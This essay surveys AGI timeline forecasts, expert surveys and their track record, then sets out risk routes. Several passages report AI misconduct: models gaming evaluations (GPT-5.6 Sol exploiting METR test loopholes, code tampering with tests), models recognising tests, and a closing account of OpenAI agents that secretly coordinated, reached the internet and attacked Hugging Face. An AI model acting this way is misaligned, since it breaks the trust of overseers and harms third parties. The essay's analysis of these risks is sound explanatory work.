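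Models' uneven performance in late 2026 fits this well. They prove famous theorems, but when they designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes unusual experiments to measure it, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

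But models have also improved at work that programs don't check. In the MIT study of office tasks, the share of results that people judged usable kept rising. Some skill evidently carries over from checkable tasks, or comes from pretraining, which needs no outside score because the next word is already in the text. "Crawl" therefore understates the pace of progress, at least for written work.

Patel replies instead that even if most work is hard to check, AI research may not be, and success there would bring progress everywhere else. A researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters a new video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements found this way also tend to help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating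 text and images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code.

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, says this skips the difficult part, which is turning a vague aim such as "good judgment" into a number that a model can't raise by cheating. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. The evidence partly supports her. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in METR's tests so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. Pretraining loss is harder to cheat if the text is new, but GPT-4o and o1 show how much it fails to measure. Patel's reply therefore works better for research on pretraining than for teaching a model to do jobs whose quality nobody knows how to measure.

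### New ideas and the proofs of autumn 2026

A related argument is that language models only recombine what people have already written, so they can't make discoveries, which general intelligence requires. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a version of this argument based on how concepts form. In this version, children mostly form the concept of a chair themselves before attaching the word to it, but language models do not gain ideas independently in that way. On this view, that ability is what people are really asking about when they ask whether AGI is near.

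In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version that the proof-checking language Lean could verify followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). AI also solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours that autumn, Patel reports, and in November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.

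These results refute the claim that models can't produce anything new. No training text contained the proofs, because nobody had found them before. One can still call the proofs recombinations of known ideas, but the same is true of most human proofs, so that description no longer distinguishes models from people.

People posed all these problems, and computers can check proofs, so a narrower claim still stands. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Better evidence of that ability would be a definition or theory that an AI introduced unprompted and that mathematicians then chose to build on.

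Patel thinks this limit matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mostly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone knows why. He gives the example of the transformer, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because its main ingredients were already known. Great persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might have been enough, and current models have both. The argument is plausible for improvements within a known approach, but less convincing if AGI needs a learning method unlike anything in the literature.

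### Chips, power and money

Computation can't grow four- or fivefold a year forever, because each larger system needs more chips, electricity and money. If progress depends on that growth, it will slow when one of these runs short. AGI is distant if it needs much more computation than the world can supply by then.

Training runs don't seem to be close to the limits set by chip production and electricity. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production the tightest constraints. That is 2,000 times 10^26 operations, a level that most of 2026's Claude models stayed below. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, a 2,000-fold increase would take five years.

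Money could run short sooner. Early in 2026, Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year. Revenue growing that fast can pay for many chips. By the end of November, however, OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months at about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two months at one company are too little to establish a trend, but investors who are paying for future growth may stop if it doesn't come soon.

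If spending on training stopped growing, chip improvements would still provide perhaps 1.3 times as much computation for the same money each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year. Together, these would make effective computation grow 7.8-fold a year, compared with 27-fold when training computation grows 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits capabilities better, progress would slow by a little over a third.

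That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that finding better algorithms takes no compute. Researchers find them by running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well, unless AI became much better at choosing which experiments to run. Scarcity is a good reason to expect slower progress after a financial shock or in the 2030s, but it doesn't show that AGI needs more computation than the world will have by then.

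### Whether success on tests adds up

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, objected to treating every AI success as a step towards general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, a joke he borrowed from his brother Stuart. Success at one task is progress towards another only if the same method can eventually achieve both, and test scores alone don't establish that it can.

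The joke fitted early AI programs, which each worked in a small artificial world with methods that failed outside it. Frontier models are harder to dismiss this way because one network handles thousands of tasks, and a model that does better on one test usually does better on others. This correlation is what allows Epoch AI's index to combine many tests into a single number. Still, tests can miss what matters for a job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level on that index but 17 points apart when tested on Epoch's own work. Dreyfus's objection has weakened for digital tasks with clear instructions but keeps most of its force for whole jobs and physical skill.

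LeCun gives a more specific reason why the current method might not lead to AGI. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent agent needs an internal model of how the world responds to its actions, so that it can predict the results of a plan before acting. He doubts that learning to predict words produces such a model. His proposed system would learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

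LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, a 1,000-word answer stays on course only 37% of the time (0.999^1000). This argument depends on the model being unable to recover, but reasoning models notice mistakes and start again. A system that solves a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours must recover from many mistakes.

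The ARC-AGI-3 results are also some evidence against LeCun's doubts about planning, since Astra worked out how unfamiliar games responded to its actions and used this to plan. But the games are tiny worlds of coloured cells, and a kitchen is much harder to model. Even if he is right that language models need a different architecture, AGI could still be near or distant, because a new architecture might take decades to develop or a company might adopt one next year.

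### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious argument that AGI is distant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They try to prove that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-like AI by learning from data.

In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia can use any learning method and draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves appropriately slightly more often than one that picks its behaviour at random.

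The proof then links her task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a source of data, the solver must tell whether some short program fits it perfectly or no such program does better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They conclude that her task is intractable too, meaning that the computation it needs grows explosively as situations get more complex. A real company with messy data faces a harder problem than this ideal engineer, so it can't succeed either.

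Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof assumes the data could follow any distribution, including ones designed to be impossible to learn, such as text that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and it is full of regularities. A problem that is intractable in general can still be manageable in the cases that matter. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but software has found it for real maps with thousands of cities.

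Guerzhoy argues that the proof would be difficult to repair. A repair would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that this particular distribution is hard. It would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

The proof also faces an empirical difficulty, because Dr Ingenia's standard is only slightly better than chance and language models already imitate human writing far better than that. Defenders of the proof can answer that it concerns how the difficulty grows, so models could succeed in short conversations and still fail in longer, more complex situations. But they would then need evidence that human behaviour becomes hard to learn in this way, which the theorem doesn't provide. Guerzhoy's reply removes the reason for thinking that mathematics rules out building AGI by machine learning,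 but leaves open whether anyone will do it.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these arguments in November 2026. Patel, who moderated, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Both think that a rapid jump to systems better than any human expert within a few years is likely enough to need a serious plan, and that the world lacks one. They also agree that antagonising China now is a mistake if controlling such systems will take a global treaty.

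Kokotajlo and Erdil used to disagree much more. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion that also included Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away and Erdil's was 40. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. The two questions are worded differently, so comparing his answers shows only roughly how much his view has changed.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI uses a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data ever more efficiently, and the feedback loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades. Erdil doubts this will happen and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly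 more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal.

This disagreement also affects how each can respond to arguments that AGI is distant. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems learn inefficiently from data, but expects automated researchers to fix that and most other limitations fairly quickly. If the loop weakens, people will have to overcome those limitations at closer to the ordinary pace. Erdil still expects substantial progress at that pace, and predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

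Confirming either prediction would not show who is right about the loop, since growing inputs could produce both results without the loop. A better test would be whether each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last when a company's researchers have no more chips than before, but only the companies have the data to check this.

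## Expert surveys, forecasts and their record

Outsiders can't yet check who is right about the feedback loop, so people who need a date for AGI often ask many informed forecasters and combine their answers. Those answers range from 2027 to the next century. Many of these forecasters now have a track record. Since 2022 they have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but their forecasts about jobs and economic growth have been more accurate.

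### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI under its demanding job-based definition, which covers every office occupation.

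The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

So 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. That date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back in:

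| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, by interpolation. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians is not exactly the median answer respondents would have given.

The panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. The question needs a rule like this because nobody could test a system in every office occupation. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects the panel to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. The panel could also agree too early, if a very impressive product persuaded its members.

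This kind of question is easy to misreport. A discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum concerns an earlier question, which asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert expected 23% of them to say so, and the institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected its report after critics, including a forum member called titotal, objected. The expected share can be very different from the probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 panelists in 100 would call progress rapid, the probability of a majority doing so would be zero. The AGI question avoids that mistake by asking for the probability of a majority, but its answers are still forecasts of panelists' opinions.

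### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks when unaided machines will outperform people at every task, assuming nothing disrupts scientific progress. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of the shift came between the last two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

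AI Impacts also asked in 2023 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to fill every occupation too, yet respondents put the two events 69 years apart. Perhaps picturing a whole job made them think of difficulties that the word "task" did not. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind.

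Analysts' choices also affect the result. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgment. For example, if three researchers give a 10%, a 20% and a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2040, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%.

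An older poll gave dates much like LEAP's. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; short version 2014) reports a survey of experts on when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave a 50% chance of it by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The headline date has hardly changed after a dozen years of rapid progress, though LEAP's standard is much harder to meet.

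The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods instead of dates in its March 2025 survey. Of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). A researcher who doubted that bigger versions of 2025's models would be enough could still have expected another method to work soon, although sceptics often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is distant. It is also unclear what counts as scaling a current approach. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models by the time of the survey, and have since found many new uses for it.

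### The AI 2027 authors and company leaders

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, although their medians were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one with a probability of, say, 15%, while most of the probability falls in later years.

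Their dates have since moved later, then earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than before, mostly because the group had improved its modelling of how AI speeds up research. Full coding automation here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

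The biggest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

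METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded the forecasters more than anything else. They calculate from these findings that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. That is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also shows that their model was missing something, which they say they could not identify.

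Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters have revised their estimates too far. METR studied the automation of AI research, but people who expect AGI late mostly doubt the next step, from automating AI research to automating all other expert work. Tadepalli also suspects that extra chips for experiments explain much of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if even a sevenfold gain were real, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

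That comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest models and GPT-5.2, which is older but still useful, rather than between AI and no AI. It is still a strong reason to distrust the larger self-reported figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between and puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

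Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, though they were not all describing the same kind of system. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of AI surpassing human intelligence.

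More recent statements from the companies tend to be about automated research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement gives no date for AGI.

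Some forecasts are too vague to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the annual *State of AI Report* by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose last prediction in October was "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition of AGI, readers won't be able to grade this one next autumn.

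### Why the answers are decades apart

The table also includes the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey between November 2024 and January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025) and the users of the forecasting site Metaculus. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, the Metaculus users' median forecast for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025.

| Who answered | When | What they dated | Even odds by |
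|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | June 2025 | A developer announces the first general AI system | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that job-based AGI exists | About 2057 |
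| AI 2027 authors | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Definitions and wording affect forecasts, as the two AI Impacts dates show, but they can't explain why AI 2027's forecast is about thirty years earlier than that of LEAP's experts. AI 2027's standard is harder in one respect, since it requires beating top experts, while LEAP's requires beating only the 90th percentile. LEAP's cost limit and the need for a majority to agree might add a few years. LEAP's experts also had to allow for regulation, wars and anything else that could delay AI, while AI 2027 assumes no such delays.

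Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the forecasts. LEAP's panelists answered before a model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so a few months of news can change a forecast a lot. The rest is probably a real disagreement about whether automated research would quickly lead to everything else.

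Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at conferences, whereas AI Digest's respondents found the survey themselves, so they were probably already following AI progress closely. Their date is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts date, though this is partly because AI Digest's survey left out physical tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more willing to answer any such survey. A panel's median can also hide deep disagreement. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

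Some forecasters also have a financial interest in what they predict. Company leaders need investors to believe that AGI is near, and a fund manager with AI holdings gains from the same belief. Other forecasters have less obvious interests. A group that warns about AGI gets more attention if AGI is close, and an academic may not want to hear that a rival method is about to succeed. These interests don't make a forecast wrong, and the best way to judge how much to discount it is to check how earlier forecasts turned out.

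### From too fast to too slow

The best-known early forecasts, made without a measured trend to extrapolate, greatly overestimated the pace of progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

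Since 2022, most of the errors have instead been underestimates of AI progress. That year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts of AI's near-term progress from subject experts and superforecasters. When the organisers checked the forecasts in 2025, both groups had underestimated progress on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and the comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

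In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a newer set of forecasts in October, including Todd's own forecasts as a LEAP panelist. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel did on the first two items in this table.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
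| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

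The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, who expected AI to take about thirty years to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in less than two years. Todd's forecast was little better, with a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and in July 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

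Even the optimists on the panel underestimated how fast AI would improve at programming. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the most bullish quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, and AI was most of the way to that score by the end of 2025.

LEAP's longer-range forecast for time horizons may also prove too slow. The median expert gave even odds of an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds of it by 2028. Recent models can reportedly finish week-long tasks. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the success curve has the same shape as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is already 40 × 0.194, or nearly eight hours.

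Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many forecasters, including Todd, predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%, so progress looks slow until shortly before scores become high.

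These results are less independent than they look in a table. One unexpectedly good year for AI makes a cautious forecaster wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so five misses may be little more evidence than one. Todd also has some stake in the conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress, on other tests and in an earlier period, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

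People with the shortest timelines made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction, by expecting progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the scenario had a score of 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would happen after 16 months. This is a very good result for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction.

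Company leaders' forecasts did surprisingly well in Todd's review. They were too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on famous predictions, counting one of five as a hit by September. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. The two results are compatible because a prediction that comes true nine months late is a miss on the Ledger but nearly right for Todd. Neither provides much evidence about how accurate the same people are five years ahead.

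### Whether forecasters were also too slow on the economy

Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue, and even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were about right on test scores but also underestimated revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. AI's use at work also grew a little faster than expected. Most forecasters thought it would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

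Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now, and Todd thinks they were right. AI revenue can multiply without noticeably changing GDP or employment because it started so small. Even $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP.

When forecasts about work have been wrong, they have more often predicted change too early than too late. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger counts both as misses, and the only prediction it counts as a hit is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had sped up AI research less than their scenario predicted, though revenue was slightly ahead. Five well-known predictions are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the trials on paid work, in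 which models with excellent test scores still failed to do the whole job.

Forecasters deserve little credit for predicting that the economy would carry on as usual for 18 months, because that prediction is nearly always right. Someone who made it every year would miss the year when the economy did change.

LEAP's panelists have begun to adjust their forecasts upward. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most by Todd's scoring, moved about twice as far as the experts.

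Nobody knows how much further forecasts should shift. AI got close to 97% on FrontierMath in about a quarter of the time Todd had expected. If LEAP's experts, who expect AGI in 2057, are wrong by the same factor, the wait would be about eight years instead of 31, and AGI would arrive in the mid-2030s. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and the forecasting record contains very little evidence about progress in occupations where good work is harder to recognise.

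## The case that AGI is dangerous, and what has been observed

Arguments that AGI could do enormous harm mostly describe three routes. People may lose control of a system that pursues a goal nobody intended, they may use a system to attack each other, or a small group may use AI to seize and keep power. Some versions of each route require much less than human-level flexibility. In 2026, several AI agents broke into real companies' computers while being tested.

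### Losing control of a system

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The argument that this could happen needs five premises:

1. Companies will build agents that work towards goals for long periods with little supervision.
2. Training will leave some of these agents with goals their developers didn't intend.
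3. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on, so such agents will tend to seek them.
4. Some agents will be able to get past the people and software watching them.
5. Nobody will be able to stop them in time once the problem is obvious.

Models are likely to learn unintended goals because developers reward something they can measure, which only partly matches what they want. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. A model could also seek access to systems without valuing power for its own sake, because an administrator's password is useful for goals as different as getting a good score and making money.

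*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that an agent with the wrong goals might still do little damage if security and monitoring are good enough, but notes that researchers disagree about whether any safeguards would be enough for highly capable systems. In a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk, the scientist Michael Nielsen responds to the common suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. He says this gets harder once powerful interests depend on the system, and asks whether anyone could now turn off Facebook.

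To escape control, an agent would have to work alone for days, plan, find security flaws and avoid detection, but it wouldn't need to be able to learn carpentry or run a shop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if the disruption were severe enough. For instance, if thousands of agents with conflicting goals brought down a country's payment system, neither people nor the agents would control it.

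### Misuse by people

An AI system can be misused even if it has no unintended goals, because it does what its user asks. The argument for this danger assumes that some cheap technology could kill a great many people, that AI can supply the expertise a user lacks, that somebody wants to use the technology, and that safeguards fail.

A few people do want to cause mass death. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders made chemical and biological weapons to bring about the apocalypse, but killed far fewer people than they intended. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one person in ten million would do the same if they could, or about 800 people worldwide. If one in a thousand of them had the skill, there would be about one capable attacker. If AI raised that share to one in ten, there would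 be 80, even though nobody had become more malicious. This is why better access to expertise could matter more than any change in motives.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that once developers release a model's weights for download, they can't recall it and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The need for materials and laboratory skill is a better obstacle, though nobody knows how much it still holds attackers back.

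To help an attacker, an AI system needs expert knowledge of one dangerous field and the ability to guide a novice, but not goals of its own or much flexibility. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic said in November 2025 it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Four months later, the best models still scored under 1% on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models.

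### Concentration of power

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. The East German secret police had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and still relied on informers. If AI could do these people's work, their refusal would no longer limit what a ruler can do. This would lead to lasting domination only if a few companies or governments controlled the best systems, someone in charge of them wanted to dominate everyone else, and courts, voters and rivals responded too late. Nielsen thinks the motive is common, because far more people want power over others than want to end the world.

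To replace soldiers and officials, AI would have to do many jobs reliably, which is close to the job-based definition of AGI. It would also have to obey orders. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would reduce the risk of losing control of it, but could help a would-be dictator unless the systems also refused illegal orders.

Each route has a version that could come before AGI:

| Route | Could come before AGI | Probably needs something close to AGI |
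|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Agents do serious damage online before anyone stops them | Agents hold out for years without human help, running their own power supply and factories |
| Misuse | A novice gets expert help with one kind of attack | One person directs AI that plans and carries out a whole campaign, including the physical work |
| Concentration of power | A small staff watches and censors a whole population | A ruler no longer needs human soldiers or officials |

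A remaining gap in flexibility is therefore only partly reassuring. It would delay the outcomes in the last column, including the most permanent ones, but those in the middle column could happen while models still fail at ordinary office jobs.

### The official review of the evidence

Bengio led more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, in reviewing evidence published before December 2025. Their findings were much firmer on misuse than on loss of control. Criminals and government-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The experts couldn't tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

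Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the conclusion about loss of control in August, citing their report. By then, new evidence had emerged that the report could not have included.

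### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure their full abilities, the company ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were probably impossible.

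Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents sending messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

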